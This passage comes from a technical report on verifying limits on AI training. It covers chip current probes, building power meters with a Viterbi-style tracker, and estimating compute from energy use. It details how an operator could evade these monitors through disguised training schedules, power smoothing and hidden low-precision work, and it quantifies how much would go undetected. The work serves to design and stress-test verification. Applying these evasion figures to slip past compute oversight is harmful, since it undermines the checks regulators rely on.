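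*On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* (Kane, Lemley and colleagues, 2000) explains why template tests can be stricter than attribute tests. Warhead designs differ so much that a range of attribute values wide enough for all of them may also admit objects that are not weapons, while a narrower range would reveal secrets. A template test compares each type of warhead with its own reference, and equipment can make the comparison without showing the secret measurements to inspectors.

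Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier resembles an attribute test because it looks for properties that training runs share. Kimpson's results suggest that it has the weakness Kane and colleagues describe. Kimpson rebuilt both versions of the classifier from the published traces and applied them to the new recordings. The hardened version labelled all the declared prompt processing as training. The version trained only on ordinary examples mislabelled 2.4% of it, but completely missed one of the three runs that used the hardest disguise. The replication was imperfect, since the rebuilt classifier was somewhat less accurate than the original even on the original traces (91% against 97%). Still, the 97% accuracy on unfamiliar models did not carry over to unfamiliar workloads on the same type of chip.

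Kimpson's check is a template test, which is useful only if the template is authentic. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) suggests that inspectors could visit a random launch site unannounced and choose a warhead from a missile on active duty, since a country has a strong reason to keep real warheads on its missiles. Inspectors can't be as sure about a chip, because the operator can change what it is running in a moment.

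Kimpson tested how errors in the reference affect the monitor. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of idle time, so an inspector would soon notice the error. An inspector would get no such warning when idling was missing from the examples but present in the recordings that set the threshold. In that case, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes and raised no false alarms. Training in the reference had a similar effect, and 90 seconds of it among 28 minutes of threshold recordings was enough to reduce detection of the hardest disguise to zero.

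A monitor that never raises an alarm may therefore be broken. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later test the monitor with work that it ought to flag. This test work has to resemble declared work about as closely as well-disguised work would. Ordinary training is not a sufficient test, because even the monitor with 90 seconds of training in its reference flagged more than 99% of ordinary training.

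Workloads also change much more than warheads do. A reference made from four minutes on one day flagged 29% of token generation on other days. The main reference, which covered several days, did much better. But inspectors would have to return constantly to a company that serves dozens of models and updates its software every week. Kimpson also did not test how the reference grows with the amount of declared work.

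### From one chip to a cluster

Neither experiment recorded a chip that was part of a large training run. Every training trace in Gargiulo and Kulp's data contained at least one complete update. Scher and Thiergart put a training step of Llama 3.1 405B at about 6.2 seconds, so a five-second trace of that run could have missed the update. Longer recordings would solve this. It is less clear what an update looks like when thousands of chips share the work, since each may update only a small part of the model and then wait for the others. In reinforcement learning, some chips may only generate text, and their work might match a template of declared token generation.

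A verifier could monitor a large site by probing a random sample of its chips. If a hidden run used 29,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, nine randomly placed probes would have a 95% chance of landing on at least one of those chips, assuming each probe recognised training reliably. A run on 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations, and 59 probes would have the same chance of detecting it. With 300 probes, the verifier could also estimate the share of chips that were training to within about five percentage points. It could not tell whether those chips were training one model or several unless it could show that their cycles were synchronised.

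More probes also produce more false alarms. At Kimpson's rate of one per probe every 8.8 hours, 300 probes would raise about 34 an hour. A verifier could investigate only when many probes raised alarms together. About 87 of the 300 would do so during the larger hidden run. This approach would fail if a change in a declared service set off the same false alarm on every chip that ran it.

The sampling calculation also assumes that the operator does not know which chips have probes. A clamp on a cable is easy to see, and the operator could train on the other chips. The verifier would have to move the probes unpredictably or monitor every chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that accurate verification might take one sensor for each data centre chip, which would mean millions of sensors. One sensor per server rack would be much cheaper but less precise. Neither experiment tested a probe on several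 chips at once.

Installation was unusually easy in these experiments because the H200 NVL is a card with its own power cable. Most large clusters use chips mounted on a shared board, with no such cable to clamp. Baker and colleagues expect that measuring each chip's power precisely may require a redesigned server with a measuring component between the chip and its power supply. Scher and Thiergart think mass production of monitoring equipment would take months to years but would not require fundamentally new technology.

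To keep the operator from tampering with the probes or bypassing them, Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident enclosures, random inspections, and checks for hidden power cables and unmetered generators. The operator would also need protection from the probes, so both sides could agree on a simple open design, and the operator could scan the devices and take some of them apart. Inspectors could read the recordings on site under supervision, so the devices would need no outside connection.

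Results from one type of NVIDIA chip may not apply to others. It is encouraging that telemetry classifiers worked across nine NVIDIA types, but nobody appears to have published a comparable current-probe test on Google's, Amazon's or Huawei's AI chips. A template recorded on the operator's own chips would avoid part of this problem because it would only have to work on that type.

### What a probe could give away

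A probe that can identify training may also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical side channels to recover the architecture and parameters of neural networks. Other attacks reconstructed users' text from the way a mixture-of-experts model distributes tokens among its sub-networks. A developer would therefore have good reason to refuse a foreign government's request to record the current in its chips at 10 million samples a second.

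Slower sampling might help protect secret information, since the classifier worked nearly as well with 1/256 of the data, but neither experiment measured how much secret information remains at the lower rate. Inspectors who record a template also see code, and Scher and Thiergart suggest that they might have to live on site with restricted communication until what they know is out of date.

Warhead inspectors have worked on this problem for decades. Their usual solution is an information barrier, a device that processes the secret measurements and displays only "yes" or "no". Yan and Glaser note that each side then has to trust the device, because a hidden flaw could leak secrets to the inspectors or make it approve a fake. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) avoids some of this reliance on trust with a physical mask, a uranium foil whose thickness the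 inspectors do not know. They can compare a warhead with the reference but cannot work out the properties of either. A chip monitor could report only whether a trace matches its template, but neither current-probe experiment tested such a barrier.

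## Simulations of detecting training from a building's power meter

A verifier that cannot put a probe on every chip could use one meter to measure the power supplied to a whole building. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The high detection rates they report depend on regular fluctuations in the building's power, which several large operators now smooth out to protect the grid.

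### Why a building's power rises and falls

The chips in a training run compute and communicate in step, so their power swings add up. If 10,000 chips each swing by 500 watts together, the building's power swings by 5 MW. If the chips varied independently, most of the changes would cancel out and the building's typical swing would be around 50 kW, because the sum of independent variations grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

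Training typically runs at about one iteration a second, or 1 hertz (Hz). Inference has no steady rhythm because its mix of requests keeps changing. Separate copies of a model also aren't synchronized, so the variations in their power draw largely cancel.

The best public measurements of this rhythm come from engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025) shows a power trace from a large production run on H100s. Power moves between nearly the chips' maximum and nearly idle, with most of the variation at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 Hz. The engineers expect swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts across a large site.

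In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues measured power ten times a second on up to 16 servers with four H100s each. During training, the standard deviation of the total power grew in proportion to the number of servers, as expected if the chips' power rises and falls together. They ran inference on only one server, so their data cannot show how much the variations of many servers cancel out during inference. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) shows the power of eight servers dropping together while they trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

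Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, recorded the power draw of one server with eight H100s once a minute. The server drew a median of 7.9 kW while training a language model and never more than 8.4 kW. These readings are useful for planning a power supply, but they are too infrequent to show a one-second cycle in power draw.

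### The simulated building

Nobody appears to have published fast readings from a building's meter during both training and inference, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated them. For training, they used a model that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability (*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, 2025). Each simulated run has a cadence between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. Power is high for 55–80% of each iteration, then falls by about 30%. Choukse and colleagues recorded a much larger drop, so the simulated signal may be weaker than that of many real runs.

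Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift to the timing of the training iterations. Each iteration ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours.

The researchers wrote the inference model themselves. It has a steady load, irregular fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz for token generation, and short bursts for prompt processing. They deliberately made the fluctuations large by treating all the inference as a single system. In a real building, fluctuations from many independent copies would partly cancel out, so training should be harder to pick out in the simulation.

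In each simulated building, one main job accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The detector must determine whether the main job is a large training run or declared inference. A meter takes 20 readings a second for five minutes.

### Following a drifting rhythm

The detector uses a technique from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves, where the frequency of a signal also wanders. It works in four steps:

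1. Cut the five-minute trace into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half.
2. Compute each frame's spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies 1/16 Hz apart, which gives 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Compare the strength of each bin with the median bin in the same frame, so that a general rise in power does not look like a rhythm.
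4. Choose one bin in each frame to form the brightest path through the whole trace, with a penalty for every jump between bins.

The score of the best path is

V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(k_j, j) − λ × Σ |k_j − k_(j−1)| ]

Here N is the number of frames, j is a frame's index, and k_j is the bin the path occupies in frame j. L(k_j, j) is the natural logarithm of that bin's strength divided by the frame's median. The first sum adds up L over all the frames. The second adds up how many bins the path moves from each frame to the next, and λ is the penalty per bin, which Kimpson and colleagues set to 1. "Max" means taking the path with the highest total.

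A bin ten times as strong as the median adds 2.3 to the total, so following such a line to the next bin raises the total even after the penalty of 1. Random noise also has a strongest bin in every frame, but that bin usually jumps around, and the penalties cancel most of what a path gains by following it. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the tracker its name, finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all, because at each frame it keeps only the best path ending in each bin.

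The tracker reports training when the score exceeds about 0.91, a level that only 1% of the simulated inference buildings reach. That score corresponds to a path about 2.5 times as strong as the median after penalties.

With the standard meter, the tracker detected every training run when the typical drift was 0.4 Hz or less, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test, which looks for a peak at one fixed frequency, detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz, because a drifting rhythm spreads its strength over many frequencies. The hardware faults that Kimpson and colleagues cite slow real runs by tens of percent. For a cadence near 1 Hz, that is a drift of a few tenths of a hertz, a range in which the tracker detected every run.

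These rates come from 200 traces of each kind. The 1% false-alarm level is based on only two inference traces, so the true rate could be a few times higher or lower.

### What kind of meter it takes

The tracker needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Detection was 94% with half-second averages but 32% with one-second averages, because the rise and fall in power cancel out when averaged over a whole cycle. Some meters filter out fast changes before sampling, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

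An instrument can easily meet this requirement, but a data centre's normal monitoring may not. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* describes Meta's system, in which the power supplies in each rack average their readings over one second and the system records a value every few seconds. Meta's engineers connected an oscilloscope to a rack to check these readings but considered it too intrusive to use everywhere. A verifier would need far fewer instruments, because only 60 main switchboards feed the five buildings of Meta's 150 MW site, which has 83,000 chips.

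### Disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues then simulated an operator who knows exactly how the detector works. They tried eight ways of disguising a run's schedule, at 46 settings in all. The tracker still flagged at least 95% of five-minute windows in 43 of the 46 settings. The fixed-frequency test did far worse, missing 88% of windows under one disguise that did not slow the chips.

Only one kind of disguise, with two forms (A and B in the table), hid most windows from the tracker. Neither form reduces the number of tokens the chips process per second, but the model learns less from each token, so the operator needs more compute to reach the same loss (the model's average prediction error).

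| | Disguise A | Disguise B |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 55% | 73% |
| Runs caught within one hour | 68% | 44% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 100% | 75% |
| Runs caught within a day | 100% | 87% |
| Extra compute for the same loss | 267% | 93% |

The paper's summary puts the extra compute needed for concealment at 93–267%, but an operator would have no reason to choose A, which needs more compute and hides less, so the relevant figure is 93%. It fell to 81% when Kimpson and colleagues tuned the training settings to suit the concealment method. With 93% more compute, a 100-day run equivalent to 10^26 ordinary operations would need about 56,000 H100s instead of 29,000.

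The overhead estimate comes from an experiment on a language model with 30 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For disguise A, a theoretical formula predicted an overhead of 163%, but the measured overhead was 267%, so extrapolating either figure to a frontier model is risky.

### From five minutes to a day

A detector that misses 73% of windows can still catch 87% of runs because a day contains 288 windows. At a 1% false-alarm rate, a building with no training run should trigger about three detections a day. If every window of a disguised run had a 27% chance of detection, the run would trigger about 78, which is easy to distinguish from three.

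To combine the windows, Kimpson and colleagues compare each window's score with those of 5,000 windows of simulated inference and find the share p that score at least as high. Each window contributes a factor of 1/(2√p), and the test raises an alarm when the running product exceeds 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the product by 5, while an ordinary window with p = 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. Five consecutive windows with p = 0.01 would set off the alarm. If the errors in different windows are independent, the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1%, however long the verifier watches. The test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent work.

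The 73% is an average over runs with different cadences. Disguise B works much better at some cadences than at others, so some runs escape detection. In 15 of the 200 simulated runs, the tracker flagged 2% of windows or fewer. That is at most about six windows a day, compared with the three expected from a building with no training run.

Watching for longer would not help much with the missed runs. In 25 of the 200 runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the test would probably never have caught them. The share caught after a month might therefore be little higher than 87%. It could be lower against a real adversary, because an operator has some control over a run's cadence, which the simulation drew at random.

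A better detector would recover part of the loss. When Kimpson and colleagues added up the evidence from all possible paths instead of using only the best one, the share of single windows detected rose from 45% to 61% for disguise A and from 28% to 36% for disguise B.

### How far the simulation matches real sites

All of these detection rates come from synthetic data. The training model at least draws on published measurements, but Ko and Zhu could not test it against readings from a whole facility because companies keep those private. Nobody has checked the inference model, which determines the false-alarm rate, against measured power. A verifier could instead set the alarm level from a building's own recordings, if it could be sure that no training was happening during them.

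The tracker searches only for cadences above 0.3 Hz, so it may miss the largest runs. Choukse and colleagues report that power can drop from about once a second to once every tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Llama 3.1 405B's training step, for example, took 6.2 seconds, a cadence of 0.16 Hz. The tracker might still detect a faster rhythm within each step. A verifier could use longer frames to search lower frequencies, but Kimpson and colleagues did not test this.

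Large sites are also harder because a single run can be a small share of their load. A run of 10^26 operations in 100 days on H100s would use about 4% of a 1 GW site's power, compared with 90% for the main job in the simulation. In a separate test, which used classifiers rather than the tracker alone, the classifiers still recognised every run when unrelated work made up half the load. Kimpson and colleagues also tried main runs as small as 20% of the load, and the tracker flagged all of them. However, the rest of the load consisted of smaller training and fine-tuning jobs with their own rhythms, so the result is little help in judging whether a small run could be detected among a lot of inference. Separate meters on each building or switchboard would make a run a larger share of what each one measures.

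Many sites will also be allowed to train small models. The tracker would respond to those runs too, and it does not measure a run's size, which must be estimated from energy use.

### Other rhythms, and training without one

Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that cycle like training but do not train a model, including a non-AI program, inference requests arriving at regular intervals, and a training program that discarded every update. More elaborate classifiers labelled at least 97% of each load's traces as training. Better analysis cannot solve this, because any detector will give the same answer for two loads with the same power trace.

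One of the five, a cycle in the chips' own power controller, appeared at 0.31–0.45 Hz on a real A100, an older NVIDIA chip. It is probably less of a problem than it looks, because controllers on different chips are not synchronized. Their combined signal should therefore weaken relative to the training signal as the number of chips grows.

Large batches of offline inference are more worrying. A company that runs a model over millions of documents may repeat the same synchronised step for days, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that this could produce a training-like cycle. The meter would then raise false alarms in window after window. Because these errors would not be independent, the 0.1% false-alarm rate for a whole run would not apply. An alarm would therefore require an inspection or a request for records before anyone treated it as evidence of a violation.

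Training might go undetected if its chips are not closely synchronised. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a loosely synchronised run, two of their three classifiers detected only 47% and 59% of its power traces, though the third detected them all. Choukse and colleagues note that asynchronous training can reduce accuracy, which helps explain why large runs still synchronise, but they urge designers to develop less synchronised methods because these would put less strain on the grid. In reinforcement learning, power use may also lack a regular rhythm during the long stretches when a model generates answers.

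### Equipment that smooths the load

Grid companies have strong reasons to want the rhythmic power swings from training removed. At certain frequencies, the swings can damage the shafts of power station turbines or set off oscillations along transmission lines. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a utility that limits power variation at frequencies from 0.1 to 20 Hz, which covers the tracker's entire search range. According to *EasyRider*, authorities have already refused some new data centres because of the instability that training can cause.

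On May 4, 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) issued an alert about computing loads after observing large drops in demand and significant oscillations within seconds, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026). The alert sets out seven actions for grid companies, although Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026) says they face no penalty for not carrying them out. The actions include better monitoring of these loads, which might give verifiers some of the fast readings they need.

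There appears to be no public count of sites that smooth their power, but most of the leading builders have worked on smoothing. Meta has run smoothing software on a very large training cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes similar software. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) reports that xAI's Colossus uses Tesla's Megapack batteries. NVIDIA has added energy storage to the power supplies for its GB300 chips. Smoothing is therefore probably common at the largest new sites and should spread as operators replace older chips.

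The main methods differ in what they would leave for a meter to find:

| Method | Reported cost | What a meter outside the chips could find |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives chips filler work during pauses | Under 3% of performance at Meta, plus energy | Little or nothing |
| A minimum power level set in the chip | 10.5% more energy in a simulation by Choukse and colleagues | A smaller swing |
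| Batteries or capacitors in the rack or building | Extra equipment, little wasted energy | The full swing, if the meter is between the store and the chips |

Partial smoothing may not defeat the tracker. In the simulations, a filter that removed half the swing around one frequency lowered the detection rate by at most two percentage points. Removing 90–100% of the swing near the middle of the frequency range cut the rate to 45–63%. The minimum power level on NVIDIA's GB200 chips still allows swings of at least 20% of a chip's rated power, which is not much less than the 30% drop in the simulated training.

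Storage can remove more, depending on its size and the length of the cycle. NVIDIA's GB300 power supplies hold 65 joules per chip. With a one-second cycle and a compute phase of 0.7 seconds, smoothing the swings completely takes about 63 joules per chip if the power swings by 300 watts, and 168 joules if it swings by 800. A six-second cycle would need six times as much. NVIDIA reports that its storage largely eliminated variations in grid power while a language model was training, but a run with longer cycles and larger swings might remain visible.

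Meta found that its software completely removed the training pulses, but it may have relied on its normal monitoring, which averages readings over a second and could have missed a small ripple. Even so, the result undermines the conclusion that hiding training from a power meter takes a lot of extra compute. Disguising the schedule may require 93% more compute, but smoothing can reduce performance by less than 3%, and the operator has an innocent reason to do it. Kimpson and colleagues list storage as a limitation and did not simulate a completely flat load.

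One suggestion is to place the meter between the storage and the chips, or to meter the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in rhythm with the training. Either would work well for a battery that serves a whole building, but storage inside the racks would require many more meters. Neither helps against filler work, which makes the chips themselves draw steady power.

A verifier might still learn something from a load that stays flat over a longer period. Smoothing that removes one-second swings leaves the difference between day and night, and in Vercellino and colleagues' simulation of a site serving users, power rose after 9 a.m. and fell after 10 p.m. Constant power around the clock at a building whose operator declares that it serves users would warrant further investigation, although a very busy service or a long batch of offline inference could produce the same pattern.

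## Estimating the amount of computation from energy use

A meter on a building may pick up the rhythm of a training run, and a probe on a chip's cable can check the type of work, as Kimpson did, but neither gives the number of operations. Because every operation uses some electricity, a verifier could estimate that number by dividing the energy a cluster used by the energy per operation. Erben and colleagues suggest a similar check for the EU, in which a regulator could infer chip-hours from energy data and compare the estimate with the developer's declared figure. The AI Act already requires developers to document their models' known or estimated energy consumption.

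Estimating computation from energy use is difficult because the energy per operation depends on choices by the operator that a meter doesn't record. For ordinary training of a known kind, these estimates are typically within 10–15% of the true amount. But if the operator is trying to hide work, a power reading alone rules out very few possibilities.

### Why the energy per operation varies

A chip calculates by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny amount of capacitance. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power as

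power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

energy per operation = α × (C ÷ N) × V²

Here C is the total capacitance of the circuits, α the fraction of it that switches in one clock cycle, N the number of operations per cycle, and V the supply voltage. Clock speed does not appear in the second formula because a faster clock raises power and the rate of operations in the same proportion. Clock speed still matters indirectly, because chips need a higher voltage to run faster.

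Kimpson and colleagues measured these effects on an NVIDIA A100 by multiplying large matrices, which takes a known number of operations. They tried 60 combinations of number format, memory use and input values.

| What changes | Highest energy per operation ÷ lowest | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 | Longer numbers need larger circuits |
| Values being multiplied | 1.88 | Zeros cause little switching |
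| Memory traffic | 1.04 | Fetching data from main memory takes extra energy |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) | Energy rises with the square of voltage |

Memory traffic has only a small effect in this task because a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times after loading it, even though reading from main memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as reading from memory on the chip. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect for work that spends most of its time fetching data, such as token generation.

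Energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) across all the combinations, and from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules with 16-bit numbers alone. Even within the narrower range, if a cluster's A100s used 50 gigawatt-hours, they could have performed anywhere from 8.2 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26 16-bit operations, which could put the total below or above the US threshold.

Energy use probably varies less than this in ordinary training, because the low end of the 16-bit range comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing. Multiplying random numbers that resemble a real model's contents used almost as much energy as multiplying patterns designed to switch as many transistors as possible.

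The overhead is uncertain too. An A100 doing no calculations drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts, depending on what it had just been doing.

Measured energy use also includes the energy for calculations that the chips repeat to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives an example in which an operator declares a run of 10^25 operations, but the chips execute 1.5 × 10^25. An estimate from energy use could therefore be 50% higher than the declared figure even if the operator is honest.

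### An estimator tested on two V100s

In 2026, a research fellow at the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory tested how well an estimator works on ordinary training. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes the first test, which ran on a small single-board computer. The estimates for 21 training workloads were off by 4.5% on average. The fellow then repeated the test on two V100 GPUs connected by a fast link.

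The V100 test used 88 workloads. Each trained a language model on random tokens with a different combination of settings, such as the model's width and depth, the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch. All used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the chips active at least 80% of the time. Standard software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices.

The first V100 estimator used three signals, all reported by the chips themselves: power, how often the memory was active, and the amount of data sent between the two chips. It subtracted the energy that did not go into arithmetic and divided the rest by a fixed energy per operation:

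operations = (energy above idle − energy for memory traffic − energy for traffic between chips − overhead) ÷ energy per operation

The fellow fitted the constants in this formula to two-thirds of the workloads and tested it on the remaining third, repeating this for 200 random splits. Each workload had ten recordings.

| Estimator | Median error |
|---|---|
| Formula with three signals | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
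| Small neural network | 10.4% |

Removing the signals for memory and inter-chip traffic made the formula more accurate. The fellow welcomed this, because power meters would be much easier for a verifier to install than taps on the links between chips. But all the workloads were busy 16-bit training jobs, so memory traffic may have used a fairly steady share of the energy. The extra signals might be more useful at a site that mixes training with inference. The neural network, which was given all three signals and the length of each job, either made some use of the extra data or found a better way to use the power readings.

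With the three-signal formula, the estimates for many workloads were off by more than 20%. The errors remained when the fellow took the median of repeated estimates for each workload, so they seem to come more from the type of workload than from noise in the readings. If so, metering thousands of chips that all work on the same job would not average the errors away.

*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* did the reverse calculation on newer hardware, with similar accuracy. It predicted a server's power draw during training from the number of operations the server performed, with a mean error of 11.5%. Using the manufacturer's maximum power rating instead gave errors of 27–37%. An outsider with only a chip's specifications should therefore expect much larger errors than one who can calibrate an estimator on similar work.

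The fellow also acted as an operator trying to mislead the estimator, using at most twice the normal chip-hours for the same number of operations. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25%. In the worst case, the estimate was 41% below the true number. Most of the other strategies had little effect on the estimates, but one led the monitor to log a single run as four separate jobs. That would matter for a threshold that applies to individual runs, though a verifier could guard against it by adding up all the work on the same chips.

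The neural network was the most accurate estimator for ordinary training, but it was also the easiest to mislead. Flexible models often have this problem because they can learn patterns that hold only for the kind of data they have seen.

An operator could probably make the estimates less accurate than these results show, because one fellow designed both the estimator and the strategies against it, and the rules prohibited interfering with the power readings. However, the fellow did not check whether the altered training would still produce a useful model, so some of the successful strategies might be less useful to an operator than they appeared.

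### The largest computation that a meter cannot exclude

Kimpson and colleagues asked how much undeclared work an operator could add before a power reading contradicted the operator's declaration, rather than trying to estimate the most likely number of operations. They express this amount, β, as a share of the machine's capacity, the number of operations it could perform at its peak rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.1, the operator could hide work equal to a tenth of that capacity without the power reading revealing it.

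The calculation assumes that the meter is perfectly accurate and that the operator cannot tamper with it. It also assumes that the verifier can confirm in some other way that the declared work ran in its declared format. Two limits then apply to the hidden work.

The energy limit comes from the verifier's uncertainty about the declared work. An honest operator's work might have had the highest possible energy per operation and the highest overhead, so the verifier cannot object until the total exceeds that level. If the work actually used the least possible energy, the difference is available for hidden operations. Let h be the declared work as a share of capacity. Then

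energy limit = s × h + b

The value of s is the difference between the most and least energy a declared operation can use, divided by the least energy a hidden operation can use. On the A100, with declared work in 16-bit arithmetic and hidden work in 8-bit integers, s is (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 2.14.

One more 8-bit operation on a chip that is already running uses an extra 0.51 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues measured this by adding increasing amounts of 8-bit work to a ten-second period and recording how much the total energy rose. The earlier experiment's figure of 0.786 picojoules is higher because it included a share of the chip's overhead.

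The value of b covers the uncertainty about overhead. With a 5% allowance for errors in the chip's energy counter, the possible overhead spans a range of 41.2 watts. An A100's peak 16-bit rate is 312 × 10^12 operations per second, and performing that many hidden operations each second would take at least 159 watts. Dividing 41.2 by 159 gives b = 0.26.

The capacity limit reflects the time left on the chip. Declared work equal to a share h of capacity takes up at least that share of the time, so

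capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

where γ is the peak rate for hidden work divided by the peak rate for declared work. An A100 can perform 624 × 10^12 8-bit operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate, so γ is 2.

Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two:

| Declared work as a share of capacity (h) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
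| 0.4 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 0.42 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

More declared work provides more cover but leaves less time. The operator chooses how much work to declare, so the verifier has to assume the worst case, where the two limits are equal. Solving for that point gives

β = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ) = 2 × 2.40 ÷ 4.14 = 1.16

A value above 1 is possible because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations, and the chip can do 8-bit operations at twice the rate. In the worst case, declared work takes 42% of the time, and the chip could spend the other 58% on 8-bit operations, which would equal 116% of its 16-bit capacity.

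For one A100 over one day, capacity is 2.7 × 10^19 operations. The uncertainty about the declared work's energy use comes to about 3.4 kilowatt-hours, and the uncertainty about overhead adds another 1.0. At 0.51 picojoules each, those 4.4 kilowatt-hours would pay for 3.1 × 10^19 hidden operations. (Integer operations are not strictly FLOP, but the US order of 2023 counted both kinds toward its threshold.)

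The worst case occurs near the typical utilisation of a large training run. At 40% utilisation, the energy limit is 1.11 and the capacity limit is 1.20. A verifier who knew only the type and number of chips would already have the capacity limit, so the meter lowers the limit by only 7%. If the hidden work also used 16-bit arithmetic, the energy limit would be about 0.75 and the capacity limit 0.60, so the meter would not lower the limit.

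These figures assume that chips can reach their published peak rates. With the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved on the A100, γ falls to 1.25 and the worst case to 0.91.

### A hidden workload that passed the test

β may overstate the danger, because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work can all be at their cheapest at the same time. To find out how much an operator could hide in practice, Kimpson and colleagues made pairs of ten-second runs on an A100. Both runs in a pair performed the same declared operations and used about the same energy, but one also performed hidden 8-bit operations. The hidden work passed if the total energy stayed within the normal variation of the honest run.

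The largest amount of hidden work that passed was 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The declared work in that test took up 0.216, so the chip did almost twice as much hidden work as declared. The formula gives an upper limit of 0.72 for that level of declared work. Across all levels of declared work, the true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

In the test that gave the result of 0.41, the repeat that used the most energy came within 1% of raising an alarm. The hidden operations were filler arithmetic and did not train a model. The test therefore shows that very different amounts of computation can use the same energy, but it does not show that an operator could hide useful training on this scale.

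### What else the verifier would need to know

Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β would fall if the verifier had more information or could make stronger assumptions. Each row of the table keeps the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added condition | Worst-case β |
|---|---|
| Meter reading and confirmed number format only | 1.16 |
| The verifier repeats the declared work on its own chips and measures the energy | 0.34 |
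| Hidden operations use at least as much energy as those in two measured transformer workloads | 0.071 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The verifier can repeat the declared work to learn what values the chip multiplied and how much energy that took. The remaining uncertainty comes from differences between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 picojoules per operation, based partly on measurements of three other A100s that agreed to within 2–3%. A difference of 0.2 picojoules, which might arise between chips from different makers, would leave β at about 0.54.

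This step also requires the verifier to know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which determines their voltage. Without it, repeating the work leaves β at about 1, hardly better than before. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no method for establishing the clock speed is ready for use. The chip could report it in a form the operator cannot forge, the site could lock it, or an antenna near the rack might detect it from the chip's radio emissions. Until one of these methods works, the three lower values in the table cannot be achieved.

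The largest proportional reduction, from 0.34 to 0.071, comes from an assumption about the hidden work rather than from a check. The original figure of 0.51 picojoules per operation is for multiplying zeros, which is useless to an operator. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, in two configurations while it processed real text, mostly in 8-bit arithmetic. The extra energy per operation was 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in the other. At 2.54 picojoules, about five times the original figure, the same spare energy allows about a fifth as many operations.

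This assumption is reasonable for today's training, but it rests on two configurations of one model on one type of chip. An operator with a strong motive might find useful computation that takes less energy, and Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their lower limit of 2.53 is a minimum for all useful work.

They also consider assuming that hidden training would use 16-bit arithmetic, because they do not think pre-training in 8-bit integers is a practical way to build a frontier model. This assumption would lower the first figure from 1.16 to 0.66. It is weaker for newer chips, which also offer an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100 lacks and that major companies probably already use in training.

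In the bottom row of the table, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from overhead. Measuring overhead directly with a trusted on-site device would reduce β to 0.030.

### Typical error and the worst case near a threshold

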